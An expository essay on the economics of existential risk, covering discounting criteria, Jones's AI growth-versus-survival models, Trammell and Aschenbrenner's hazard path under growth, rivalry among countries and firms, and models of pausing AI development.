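| ρ of 0.1% per period | 47 |
| Half the weight on welfare discounted at 0.1%, half on its long-run level | 68 |

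**A finite horizon** makes every total finite, but the best delay then grows with the square root of the horizon, so a horizon 100 times as long makes the delay ten times as long. Using a finite horizon is reasonable when there is good evidence about when the future will end. If the planner picks an end date only to get an answer, that date largely determines the answer, and the planner gives no weight to anyone who lives after it.

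**Bounded value** limits how much good a whole history can contain. The total can approach this limit as welfare accumulates, as in Bommier's function φ. In the delay example, a society that survives for ever reaches the limit whether its welfare is 1 or 1.1, so the technology adds nothing and isn't worth even a one-in-a-trillion risk. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory timid if it allows people to pass up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. They see timidity as the alternative to the recklessness of unbounded theories. Arntzenius and colleagues regard a ban on unbounded utility as a last resort.

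**Chichilnisky's criterion** gives separate weight to the present and to the very long run. Chichilnisky worried that discounting makes the distant future irrelevant. She writes that, at a discount rate of 5% a year, the world's output 200 years from now has a present value of a few hundred thousand dollars, about the price of an apartment. World output was roughly $30 trillion a year in the mid-1990s, so the correct figure is nearer $2 billion, which is still very little for a whole planet's output.

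She proposes two conditions. The present must not be a dictator, which would mean that whenever one stream is better than another, nothing that happens after some date could change that. Nor may the future be a dictator, with the ranking unaffected by changes to any finite number of early periods. Together with continuity and independence, these conditions lead to a sum of two terms, one for welfare at particular dates and one for the long run. For a stream that settles down, a simple version is

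(1 − θ) × discounted average welfare + θ × long-run welfare

where θ is between 0 and 1. If welfare is constant at u, expected welfare in the long run is S_∞ × u, so a gain in S_∞ keeps some weight however late its benefits come.

Chichilnisky (2009), in *Avoiding extinction*, finds that this is equivalent to maximising discounted utility under a constraint that secures long-run survival. The constraint resembles a risk budget, and ordinary discounting applies to everything that doesn't threaten to breach it.

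Lauwers points out that for streams that don't converge, the criterion's long-run term again has no explicit description. This doesn't matter when welfare is constant, because survival probabilities never rise and so always have a limit. He also notes that the criterion violates stationarity. If each generation applies the formula afresh, it gives full weight to its own near future, which earlier planners had discounted, and it may abandon their plan.

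It can also lead to endless delay. Suppose a project uses up 80% of one period's welfare and then raises welfare by 1% for ever. At a ρ of 2%, the discounted gain is worth only about half a period's welfare, so postponing the project always improves the discounted term. The long-run term is the same whatever the starting date, provided the project does start. Each postponement is therefore an improvement, but never starting forgoes the long-run gain and is worse than starting late enough.

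**A small positive ρ** keeps total welfare finite if welfare at each time is bounded, and it satisfies all five of Koopmans's conditions. In his Nobel lecture, Koopmans said that discounting denied distant generations a permanently higher level of consumption, and called this "perhaps a pity, but not a sin."

An example from Lauwers makes that harder to accept. If every generation cuts a forest at a sustainable rate, each has a welfare of 0.25. Alternatively, the first n generations can spare the forest and have 0.1 each, the next n can cut it down and have 1 each, and all later generations have zero. However small ρ is, some n gives the second plan a weighted average of about 0.30, so the planner chooses to destroy the forest.

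At a ρ of 0.1% per generation, the forest lasts about 1,600 generations, and halving ρ only doubles that time. By the same calculation, a plan that ended in human extinction would be the best choice if extinction also meant zero welfare for ever and the generations before it gained enough.

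## How much risk a given gain is worth

Once a planner has put a finite value on the future, she can judge any single risk by comparing what people would gain by taking it with what they might lose. How much risk is worth taking depends on whether the gain is temporary or permanent, and on how much people still benefit from extra wealth as they get richer.

### The break-even rule

The earlier formula for break-even risk, G/(V + G), was for a gain that the catastrophe would also destroy. If people instead enjoy the gain this year whatever happens, they risk only V, the value of everything after it. The expected loss is then r × V, so the risk is worth taking if

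rV ≤ G

The break-even risk is therefore G/V, which is almost the same for small risks.

If V never rises above some finite limit and G never falls below some positive amount, the break-even risk is always at least that amount divided by that limit. A society that takes its break-even risk every year, or even a tenth of it, will therefore eventually suffer the catastrophe.

For example, let ordinary welfare be one unit a year, and suppose the risk brings a gain of 1% of a year's welfare. At a ρ of 2%, V is 50 units, so the break-even risk is 0.01/50, or 0.02% a year. At a ρ of 0.1%, V is 1,000 and the break-even risk is 0.001% a year. These figures still hold if people take the same gamble every year, because at break-even the extra welfare exactly offsets the extra danger and V stays the same. In general,

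break-even hazard rate = ρ × (gain as a share of welfare)

The planner who discounts at 2% accepts a risk of 0.02% a year, knowing that it makes catastrophe certain eventually, after an average wait of 5,000 years. She accepts it because nearly all the weight in her calculation falls on the next two centuries, so the risk lowers the value of the future by only about 1%, which the gain offsets. At a ρ of 0.1%, the accepted risk is lower and the average wait is 100,000 years, but catastrophe is still certain eventually.

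If ρ is zero and there are no unavoidable hazards, no constant risk is worth running for a constant gain. But an unavoidable hazard acts like a positive ρ. If natural hazards posed a risk of 1 in 870,000 a year, a planner with no time preference would accept a further risk of 1 in 87 million a year for the 1% gain.

The break-even risk keeps falling towards zero only if V grows without limit or the gain shrinks relative to V. Economic growth can cause either.

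### Jones's choice between growth and survival

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, applies this kind of reasoning to a technology that makes people permanently richer but might kill everyone. While the AI runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g and the hazard rate is δ. The planner chooses T, the number of years to run it. To keep the mathematics simple, all the growth and all the danger come at once, and the survivors then have the same consumption for ever. If the population is N, expected welfare is

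e^(−δT) × (N/ρ) × u(c), where c = c_0 e^(gT)

Running the AI a little longer loses welfare at a rate of δ × u(c) × N/ρ. It also adds welfare at a rate of g × u′(c)c × N/ρ, where u′(c) is the utility of one more unit of consumption. The planner should carry on as long as

δ × v(c) ≤ g, where v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c)c)

The quantity v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones takes a typical value of about $10 million for an American life and spreads it over 40 remaining years. That gives $250,000 a year, roughly six times the average American's annual consumption of $40,000.

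N and ρ both cancel. The higher consumption and extinction would both be permanent, so discounting shrinks the gain and the loss in the same proportion. A planner with a ρ of 0.1% makes the same choice here as one with a ρ of 2%.

Jones assumes 10% growth a year, which he chose to give AI the benefit of the doubt, and an extinction risk of 1% a year, which he admits is invented. Under these assumptions, the planner should run the AI until the value of a year of life rises from six years of consumption to ten. How soon that happens depends on γ. In the table, today's consumption is 1.

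| γ | v(c) | Consumption at the end | Years of use | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 6 + ln c | 54.6 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 7c − 1 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4.4% |
| 3 | 6.5c² − 0.5 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2.4% |

With log utility, v reaches 10 when ln c reaches 4, so consumption has to rise about 55-fold. At 10% growth a year, that takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving them is e^(−0.4), or 67%. Expected welfare rises by only about 12%, from 6 units a year to 6.7, despite a one-in-three chance of extinction. If people with a γ of 2 ran the AI for the same 40 years, their expected welfare would fall to about 4.7.

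At an extinction risk of 2% a year, the planner never turns the AI on, whatever γ is. The growth would justify that risk only if a year of life were worth no more than five years of consumption, and it is already worth six. The highest acceptable risk at the start is therefore the 10% growth rate divided by six, or about 1.7% a year. Near that limit, a higher annual risk leads to a lower total risk because the planner runs the AI for less time. At 1.5% a year, the log-utility planner runs it for under seven years and accepts a total risk of about 10%.

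### The risk schedule implied by the model

Jones fixes the annual risk and asks when to stop taking it. His condition also gives the highest annual risk worth accepting at each level of wealth, which is g/v(c). The next table shows this risk for a society that grows at 2% a year, roughly the American average over the past 150 years, and could not grow without taking the risk. The last column gives the society's chance of surviving forever if it always takes the highest acceptable risk.

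| γ | Today | After 100 years | After 500 years | Survival for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33% | 0.58% | 0.99% | 0 |
| 1 | 0.33% | 0.25% | 0.125% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.33% | 0.04% | 1 in 7.7 million | 86% |
| 3 | 0.33% | 0.006% | 1 in 160 billion | 92% |

With log utility, the acceptable risk is 2%/(6 + 0.02t), which eventually falls in proportion to 1/t. As we saw earlier, a risk that falls this slowly makes catastrophe certain eventually. With a γ of 2, the acceptable risk falls exponentially at about the economy's growth rate, and with a γ of 3, it falls at about twice that rate. With a γ of 0.5, it rises towards 1% a year as people get richer.

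There is a simple reason for the last column. The ratio g/v(c) is the rate at which utility grows, as a share of its current level. If the hazard rate always equals that, survival falls exactly as fast as utility rises, and so

S_t = u(c_0)/u(c_t)

A society that always takes break-even risks ends up with the same expected welfare as if it had never grown. Under log utility, which has no upper limit, its chance of survival falls to zero. With a γ of 2, utility can rise only from 6 to 7, so its chance of survival can't fall below 6/7. These results don't depend on how fast the economy grows.

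So with γ above 1, maximising expected value can produce a finite total risk without anyone setting a risk budget. But this schedule treats each step of growth as a separate choice. A planner who expects more growth later, or can pay for safety, has to choose the whole path of risk together, which is a harder problem.

The fall also depends on utility having a fixed upper limit. Tom Houlden (2024), in a forum post also called *The AI Dilemma*, reports Philip Trammell's doubt about this. Unlimited money can probably buy a better life today than it could 1,000 years ago, because there are new medicines and other new products. The limit may therefore rise over time. If new products kept raising utility by 0.1% a year for ever, and people could get them only by taking risks, a risk of 0.1% a year would stay worth taking.

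### Unlimited wealth and longer lives

In a second model, Jones replaces the yearly hazard with a single risk at the start. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, either growth jumps to 10% a year or consumption immediately becomes infinite, which Jones calls a singularity. AI may also halve the death rate. The table shows the highest one-off risk of extinction worth taking in each case.

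| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

With a γ of 2 or 3, infinite consumption is worth barely more risk than 10% growth, because utility soon approaches its limit either way. With log utility or a γ below 1, infinite consumption justifies any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this result unappealing and notes that a large economic literature uses a γ above 1.

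Longer lives change the result far more than wealth does, because extra years of life, unlike extra wealth, don't lose value as people get more of them. In this model, the death rate and the planner's time preference, net of births, together discount the future at 2% a year. Halving the death rate lowers that to 1.5%, which raises the present value of constant welfare from 50 years' worth to 66.7. That increase alone justifies a risk of 1 − 50/66.7, or 25%, and accounts for most of the risk tolerance in the last two columns.

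This result depends on the population being larger. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths mean faster population growth. He responds to this concern with another example, in which the number of births each year stays the same and lives become twice as long. A planner who doesn't discount would accept a 50% risk for that gain. But the population doubles in this example too. If births fell enough to keep the population the same, longer lives would add no value in the model, because it sums the years lived regardless of who lives them.

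*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) has even higher acceptable risks because it counts only people who already exist. If a superintelligent AI would raise their average remaining life from 40 years to 1,400, launching it increases their life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone is below about 97%. If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. The comparison suits people who will die anyway, but not later generations, whose interests he sets aside for future work.

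In Jones's second model, putting more weight on the future lowers the acceptable risk if AI only raises consumption, but raises it if AI also lengthens lives. With a γ of 2, lowering the discount rate by about 1.5 percentage points reduces the acceptable risk for infinite consumption alone from 7.1% to 3.1%, and removing discounting reduces it to zero. People would have got rich anyway at 2% growth, so AI only brings the benefits forward, while extinction is permanent. If AI also halves the death rate, putting more weight on the future raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because the larger population adds welfare for a very long time.

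### Growth without AI, and the option to pause

Jones's first model assumes that the economy stops growing when the AI is off. Houlden instead assumes that it still grows at 2% a year. This cuts the optimal period of use from 37 years to 15 when γ is 1.01, which is very close to log utility. When γ is 2, the planner no longer turns the AI on at all. The AI is less worth the risk because it now adds only 8 of the 10 percentage points of growth, and because people have a richer future to lose.

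He also lets people pause before they start the AI, which raises growth to 30% a year once it is running. The annual extinction risk begins at 1% and falls by 10% or 20% for each year of the pause. In his original table, people paused only if they discounted the future only slightly or if extra wealth kept much of its value. In August 2025 he reported that the code had produced a local optimum, a plan better than slightly different ones but not the best overall. With the corrected code, pausing is worthwhile in more cases.

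The best length of pause depends heavily on the discount rate, ρ. With a γ of 2 and a risk that falls by 10% a year, the best pause in this model is about two and a half years at a ρ of 5%, and about 14 years at a ρ of 2%. After the 14-year pause, people run the AI for six years instead of two and a half, but their total extinction risk is 1.5% instead of 2.4%. These figures reflect only the fall in risk, not anything people might learn about its size while they wait.

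### Paying to reduce the risk

The break-even rule also implies that a reduction in risk is worth buying if it costs less than the reduction multiplied by V. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that people will develop AI and asks how much they should pay to make it safer. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. He notes that Americans gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when they faced a mortality risk of around 0.3%.

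In his main example, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in ten years' time. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and the first year's GDP spent removes half of the removable part, which lowers the risk to 0.75%. He concludes that people should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, even if they care only about themselves.

That figure looks much too high on his own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP and lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, to 0.67%. Jones values the life people would have left by then at about 120 years of consumption, so the reduction is worth only about 0.4 years of GDP (the model treats GDP and consumption as the same). People would be paying about four times what the reduction is worth. The cause seems to be that his equation compares the cost of one year's spending with the benefit of ten years'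 spending.

If we count all ten years of cost, selfish people in this example should spend nothing. Spending is worthwhile for them only if the initial risk is above about 2.4%. At 5%, one of the median estimates in the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, they should spend about 8% of GDP a year. In his simulations, the average best amount is 8.1%, and a third of the runs give zero. The simulations use the same equation, so their spending estimates are probably too high as well.

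Caring about future people makes more difference than Jones's own results suggest. When he gives them enough weight to triple the value of survival, his figure rises from 15.8% to 29.5%. With the full cost included, the same weight raises the best amount to spend from zero to nearly 3% of GDP a year at a risk of 1%. A large spending programme may still be right, but at low levels of risk the argument for it has to rely on either future generations or cheaper ways to reduce the risk.

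### Future people, consent and the value of a life

Jones's first model includes future people, with a constant population for ever, but their number cancels out because they share the gain as well as the danger. If the gain were temporary, they would matter a great deal. Suppose the extra consumption from AI lasted only 50 years, perhaps because people would have found safer ways to get equally rich by then. The acceptable risk of 1.7% a year would fall to about 1.1% at a ρ of 2%, but to 0.08% at a ρ of 0.1%.

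The model also has one planner who chooses on everyone's behalf, although people at different incomes would choose differently. With a γ of 2 and 10% growth, someone who consumes half the American average should accept an extinction risk of 4% a year, someone at the average 1.7%, and someone at twice the average only 0.8%. But everyone has to live with the same risk, including those who wanted less and have not consented to it. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), Jones says that AI entrepreneurs may tolerate more risk than the average person, and he expects people in poor countries to be more willing to gamble than people in rich ones.

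All the numbers also depend on the assumption that a year of life is worth six years of consumption. Under that assumption, with 10% growth and 1% annual risk, the log-utility planner accepts a total extinction risk of 33%. She would accept 45% if a year of life were worth four years of consumption, and 18% if it were worth eight. If it were worth ten or more, she would never turn the AI on.

It may also be a mistake to use the value of one person's life to judge the risk of everyone dying. Jones acknowledges that in his model, a 10% chance of extinction is as bad as the certain death of a tenth of the population, because each person has a 10% chance of dying in both cases. Many people think the risk of extinction is worse, and he says that accounting for this could lower the acceptable risks. One reason to agree with them is that extinction would prevent future generations from existing,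 while a population can recover from losing a tenth of its members.

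## Economic growth and the optimal path of risk

Jones's planner decides how long to run one dangerous technology. A growing society has a harder problem, because new technologies keep arriving while people get richer and can afford more safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner work out the best path of risk for such a society. In their December 2024 draft, the hazard rate on this path rises and then falls, and it can fall fast enough to leave a good chance of surviving for ever.

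Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who thought that inequality rises and then falls as countries develop. Aschenbrenner proposed it for existential risk in a September 2019 draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, best known in its 2020 version. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that consumption drove the risk in that model, while the most worrying dangers plausibly come from technology. In the 2024 draft, better technology raises the hazard directly.

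### The planner's choice

The level of technology, A, is the most that people could consume. The planner lets them consume a share x of it and gives up the rest for safety, so consumption is C = Ax. The sacrifice may be spending, for example on pandemic detection, or a ban on a profitable but risky way of producing something. The hazard rate is

δ = δ̄A^α x^β

where δ̄ is a constant that sets the overall scale. Since α is positive, new technology makes the world more dangerous if x stays the same. But β is larger than α, so a society that kept its consumption fixed and spent all further growth on safety would become safer. (If β were smaller than α, people could lower the risk only by consuming less and less.) β is also above 1, which gives safety diminishing returns.

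Technology grows at a constant rate g. The planner chooses x at every date to maximise

∫ e^(−ρt) S_t u(C_t) dt, where u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ)

or u(C) = ln C if γ is 1. A consumption level of 1 makes life exactly as good as death.

To find the best x, suppose the planner raises it by 1%. Consumption rises by 1%, which adds 1% of C^(1−γ) to utility. The hazard rate rises by about β%, and a catastrophe would destroy the continuation value V, so the expected loss is β% of δV. If she is making any sacrifice at all, the gain and the loss must be equal:

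C^(1−γ) = βδV

This is the first-order condition, and most of the model's results follow from it.

In a poor society, the gain from consuming more is larger than the loss even when x is 1, so the planner gives up nothing for safety. The hazard rate then rises at a rate of αg. Sacrifice begins when the two sides become equal at x = 1, which happens when

A^(−(α+γ−1)) = δ̄βV

As long as α + γ is above 1, the left side falls as technology improves. The right side rises because the future becomes more valuable, so the two sides meet only once. After that date, the planner keeps them equal by choosing

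x = (δ̄βA^(α+γ−1)V)^(−1/(β+γ−1))

### Why survival requires γ above 1

Rearranging the first-order condition gives the hazard rate once sacrifice has begun:

δ = C^(1−γ)/(βV)

If γ is above 1, V can never exceed 1/(ρ(γ − 1)), because utility has an upper limit. Consumption keeps growing, so C^(1−γ) shrinks towards zero and the hazard rate shrinks with it. In the long run the hazard rate falls at a constant proportional rate of

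(β − α)(γ − 1)g/(β + γ − 1)

A hazard that falls like this has a finite sum, so humanity may survive for ever.

If γ is exactly 1, C^(1−γ) is always 1, and the hazard rate falls only because V grows. With logarithmic utility and exponential growth, V grows by roughly the same amount each year, so the hazard rate approaches ρ/((β − α)gt). It falls in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow to prevent eventual catastrophe.

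If γ is below 1, V grows in proportion to C^(1−γ). The planner has more to lose each year, but the value of the extra consumption grows just as fast. The hazard rate therefore settles at a positive constant, which makes catastrophe certain eventually.

The next table gives the long-run results when g and ρ are both 2% a year, α is 1 and β is 2.

| γ | Growth of consumption | Hazard rate | Chance of surviving for ever |
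|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% a year | settles at 0.5% a year | zero |
| 1 | 1% a year | falls as 1/t | zero |
| 1.5 | 0.8% a year | falls by 0.4% a year | above zero |
| 2 | 0.67% a year | falls by 0.67% a year | above zero |
| 3 | 0.5% a year | falls by 1% a year | above zero |

The threshold at γ = 1 does not depend on ρ. If γ is above 1, even a very impatient planner leaves humanity some chance of lasting survival. She aims only to protect the next few generations, but each generation is richer than the last, so the protection keeps getting stronger. The chance may still be tiny. As γ falls towards 1, risk declines more slowly and the probability of long-run survival goes to zero.

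Trammell and Aschenbrenner also prove that, for a much wider class of hazard functions, the hazard goes to zero whenever γ is above 1 and consumption grows without limit. Survival, however, requires consumption to grow faster than roughly t^(1/(γ−1)), which is t² when γ is 1.5. If safety requires giving up too much consumption, the planner may prefer to stop consumption growth, and the risk then generally does not disappear.

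### What the simulation implies

For their simulation, Trammell and Aschenbrenner set ρ and g at 2%, γ at 1.5, α at 1 and β at 2. The simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and the present is year 75. They chose δ̄ to give a hazard rate of about 0.1% a year today, and they chose α and β partly to make the rise and fall in risk easy to see. The values in the table below follow from their equations.

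| Years from now | Hazard rate per year | Consumption (today = 1) | Share given up for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11% | 1 | none |
| 25 | 0.18% | 1.6 | none |
| 100 | 0.12% | 2.9 | 61% |
| 300 | 0.05% | 14 | 97% |
| 1,000 | 0.003% | 3,600 | 99.999% |

The probability of long-run survival from today is about 65%. Only about a twelfth of the remaining cumulative risk comes before the peak. The rest builds up during the decline, because the hazard falls by 0.4% a year and so takes 173 years to halve.

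The last column shows how much of their potential consumption people give up in the model. A century from now they give up three-fifths of it, and later almost all of it. They still get richer, but much more slowly than their technology would allow. The model does not address whether any real society would accept this.

A more patient planner would sacrifice consumption much sooner. If ρ were 0.1% and everything else stayed the same, she would give up about 62% of potential consumption today. The hazard rate would drop immediately to about 0.016% a year, and the probability of long-run survival would be about 96%. The value of ρ therefore has a very large effect on how likely survival is, though it doesn't affect whether survival is possible.

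Growth can partly substitute for patience. In the simulation, a permanent 10% improvement in technology eventually lowers the hazard rate at each date by about 2%, while dividing ρ by 1.1 lowers it by about 7%. Growth has the larger effect only if γ is above 3.

The value of β is another weak point. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley estimate that $400 billion of well-chosen spending would reduce the risk of existential catastrophe over the next decade from 1.85% to 1.75% or less. From this estimate, Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate that β would have to be at least 87, because such a small sacrifice removes more than 5% of the risk.

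With a β of 87 and the other values unchanged, the planner would have been spending on safety since 1949. She would now be giving up about 3.5% of potential consumption, and the hazard rate would be about 0.005% a year instead of 0.1%. Actual efforts look much smaller. Ord estimated spending specifically on existential risk at about $100 million a year in 2020, although this excludes the cost of regulation and of measures against smaller disasters.

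Either reducing risk costs more than Shulman and Thornley think, or government policy is far from optimal. They argue that governments do too little to reduce risk, even at ordinary discount rates. Their estimate also covers only a small increase in spending, so it cannot show what giving up half of all consumption would achieve.

The sharp peak is less of a problem. In the simulation, the hazard rises only while people do nothing about it. This doesn't fit the past century, when safety efforts and danger probably rose together. A different hazard function, in which the very first spending on safety is extremely effective, removes this feature without changing the long-run results.

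### Faster growth when the risk comes from a state

Suppose for now that the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. If progress from one level to another takes half as long, humanity is exposed to the dangers of that stretch for half as long, and the cumulative risk from it also halves. Trammell and Aschenbrenner express this by adding up the risk over levels of technology instead of over time:

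X = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA

where Ȧ is the speed of progress at level A. Raising Ȧ can only make the integral smaller.

Faster growth brings the peak closer and raises the hazard rate in the near future, so it may still look dangerous to the people living through it, although they would have had to pass through the peak anyway. If cumulative risk is infinite, a temporary acceleration makes no difference, but a permanent one might make that risk finite.

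The planner's response strengthens this effect. If people expect faster growth, the future is worth more, so once they have begun to make sacrifices for safety, they spend more on it at each level of technology.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider a sudden leap that gives today's world the technology it would otherwise have had in ten years. The leap skips ten years with a hazard rate slightly above 0.1%, which lowers cumulative risk by about 0.011 and raises the probability of long-run survival by about 0.7 percentage points. This is a small gain for such an enormous economic change, so growth is not a very powerful way to reduce risk in this simulation.

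Stopping growth permanently does far more harm. If technology stayed at today's level, the planner in the simulation would still give up nothing for safety, and the hazard rate would stay at 0.11% a year forever. Catastrophe would eventually be certain, occurring after about 930 years on average. In *The Risks of Stagnation*, published in Works in Progress, Aschenbrenner argues that people would be stuck at a dangerous level of technology without ever becoming rich enough to care sufficiently about safety.

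Going back to earlier technology would not help either. If a disaster returned the world to the technology of 1924, the hazard rate might drop for a while, but people would then have to go through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again. With enough repeats, one would presumably end in catastrophe.

Even endless growth can be too slow. If technology grows in proportion to t^k instead of exponentially, survival is possible only if

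k > (β + γ − 1)/((β − α)(γ − 1))

(The draft prints α − β by mistake.) With the simulation's values, k must be above 5, so technology that improved by the same amount every year would leave no chance of surviving for ever.

These results hold only if γ is above 1. With a γ of 0.5, growth would push the hazard rate towards 0.5% a year, while stagnation would keep it at 0.11%. Catastrophe is eventually certain in both cases, but growth would shorten the average time until it happens from about 930 years to a few hundred.

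They also require safety to advance along with technology. Safety measures might instead improve on a fixed timetable, perhaps because treaties and institutions take time to build. In an example from the Trammell and Aschenbrenner slides, the hazard rate is proportional to A/(1 + t)². If it starts at 1% a year and technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the cumulative risk is 0.02 and the chance of surviving forever is 98%. If technology grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the cumulative risk is infinite and that chance is zero.

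The effect of faster growth on risk therefore depends largely on what makes people safer. Faster growth brings safety sooner if safety comes from wealth or better technology, but if safety comes with the passage of time, faster growth only brings the danger sooner.

### Russian roulette and other transition risks

Jones studied transition risk in a 2016 article, *Life and Growth*, with a model he called Russian roulette. As *when technology goes bad* explains it, people choose whether to innovate. Innovation makes them richer by a constant proportion, such as 2% a year, but there is a small chance they invent something that kills them.

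The break-even rule from Jones's AI model applies here too. Suppose each year of innovation raises consumption by 2% and has a 0.1% chance of killing everyone. Innovation is then worth continuing until a year of life is worth 20 years of consumption. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption today and γ is 2, people should stop after about 55 years, when their consumption has tripled, with a total risk of about 5%. With log utility, they should continue for 700 years, with a total risk of about 50%. With a γ of 0.5, they should never stop, because a year of life never becomes valuable enough, and catastrophe is eventually certain.

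Humanity can therefore survive with log utility in Jones's model, but not in the model with state risk, because people in Jones's model face no further risk once they stop innovating. State risk comes from technology that already exists, so people can never reduce it to zero.

As with any fixed series of risky steps, speed makes no difference to total risk in the roulette model. To cover other cases, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard rate depend on the speed of progress:

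δ = δ̄A^α Ȧ^ζ x^β

If x does not change, doubling the speed of progress multiplies the hazard rate by 2^ζ and halves the time spent at each level. The total risk from that stretch of progress is therefore multiplied by 2^(ζ−1), so it stays the same if ζ is 1, as in Jones's model, and doubles if ζ is 2. Total risk might double in this way if laboratories in a hurry skipped checks, or if several experiments run at once could go wrong in ways that none of them would alone.

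If the planner has already begun to sacrifice consumption for safety, faster progress can lower total risk at much higher values of ζ, because the extra danger leads her to spend more on safety. With γ above 1, a brief acceleration then lowers the risk as long as

ζ < 1 + β/(γ − 1)

With the simulation's values for β and γ, the limit is 5. But that limit applies only after sacrifice begins, which is 25 years away in the simulation. Until then the limit is 1, so if progress is riskier when it is faster, speeding it up today would add to total risk.

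Trammell and Aschenbrenner also warn that this model understates the sacrifice needed for safety during rapid progress, since it assumes that a single sacrifice protects against every experiment under way. That assumption is reasonable for wastewater monitoring, which can detect a new pathogen from any laboratory, but not for protective equipment, which every laboratory needs for itself.

### The version of December 2025

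In the version of 23 December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner turn from the effect of an acceleration to the growth rate that would minimise cumulative risk. They conclude that this rate is typically positive and "may easily be high". There is a trade-off between consumption and survival only above this rate, because below it slower growth makes people poorer without making them safer.

2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, quotes a passage on what limits the safest growth rate. If the hazard rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments, faster growth increases transition risk, which can make the safest rate finite. But the safest rate stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

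A simple example shows how the two kinds of risk combine. Suppose the state of the world carries a risk of 0.1% a year. At today's pace, new experiments add 0.4% a year, and this second risk grows with the square of the pace. If m is the pace relative to today, the risk from making what is now one year's progress is

0.1%/m + 0.4% × m

At today's pace this comes to 0.5%. It falls to a minimum of 0.4% at half that pace, but rises to about 1% at a tenth of it, because each step then takes ten years. If experiments added only 0.025% a year at today's pace, twice today's pace would be safest.

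2PM goes too far in concluding from the paper that slowing down usually makes catastrophe more likely and helps only under "extremely narrow conditions". The theorem rules out stopping forever when there is any state risk, but it does not show that the world is now growing more slowly than the safest rate. Whether it is depends on how large the two kinds of risk are and how quickly transition risk rises with speed, and nobody has good measurements of either.

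### Rivals instead of a planner

No single planner decides how much risk the world takes. Shulman made this objection in the discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, arguing that people take such risks mainly because of rivalry, not because of their level of consumption. Countries with nuclear weapons, for example, could easily live without them but keep them because other countries have them.

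We can extend the simulation to see how much this matters. Suppose ten identical countries each cause a tenth of the hazard and each cares only about its own people. A country that spends on safety now bears the whole cost but gets only a tenth of the benefit, so it makes sacrifices only up to the point where

C^(1−γ) = βδV/10

For the same consumption and V, the countries accept ten times the hazard rate that a single planner would. They start to sacrifice about 105 years from now instead of 25, and by then the hazard rate has reached 0.9% a year. The probability of long-run survival is about 10% instead of 65%.

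But the risk still rises and then falls, eventually by 0.4% a year as before, and survival still requires γ to be above 1. Faster growth also still lowers total risk, because each country's safety spending depends on its level of technology. Without a planner, the outcome is far worse, but this doesn't by itself reverse the case for growth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that slowing technology could lower cumulative risk if the policy failure were severe and lasting enough.

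An arms race could be such a failure. In the ten-country example, a country that spends on safety loses only some consumption, but in an arms race it may also fall behind its rivals. The fear of defeat does not necessarily fade as countries get richer, and they may even use their greater wealth to race faster.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, analyse a race between firms to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broad human-level abilities. Giving each firm more resources always brings forward the expected arrival of AGI, but it can raise or lower the conditional risk of doom, with the direction changing at a cutoff. They find that mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments or a cautious public competitor can improve welfare in some circumstances. The effect of growth on risk therefore depends partly on how the industry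 is organised, which a model with a single planner leaves out.

Wealth might still end a race eventually. In the draft paper *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026), which has two models, competitors stop racing once they are rich enough, provided that racing increases their consumption. The outcome is often still worse than a planner would choose. A team with a large lead can sometimes adopt the best level of safety and still win. This gives some support to the idea that safety is a luxury even for rivals, but if they are racing for power over each other, getting richer may not make them want that power any less.

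A smooth curve over several centuries may also misdescribe the risk if most of the danger comes from one technology within a few years. Growiec and Prettner (2025) instead set out separate scenarios of growth and existential risk for transformative AI in *The Economics of p(doom)*.

### When a pause buys safety

The case against slowing down changes if people can use the extra time to make the next step safer. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power between customers, research on stronger systems and research on safety. Knowledge about safety builds up and protects against every later system. During a pause, the company takes no new steps, but its existing systems remain dangerous.

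A short pause lowers total risk if

mH > w

where m is the share by which a month of safety research cuts all later hazards, H is the cumulative risk still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard of standing still. If safety research achieves nothing, m is zero and a pause only adds exposure, as in the stagnation argument above.

In Gan's scenario, developing AI at full speed for 18 months has a 75% chance of causing an irreversible loss of human control, so the cumulative risk H is 1.386 at the start. A month of research cuts later hazards by about 8.6%, and the hazard of waiting is only 0.24% a month. Pausing for a month at the start therefore removes about 0.119 of cumulative risk and adds about 0.002. By month 16 a pause no longer helps, because the existing system is already very dangerous and little of the future risk remains.

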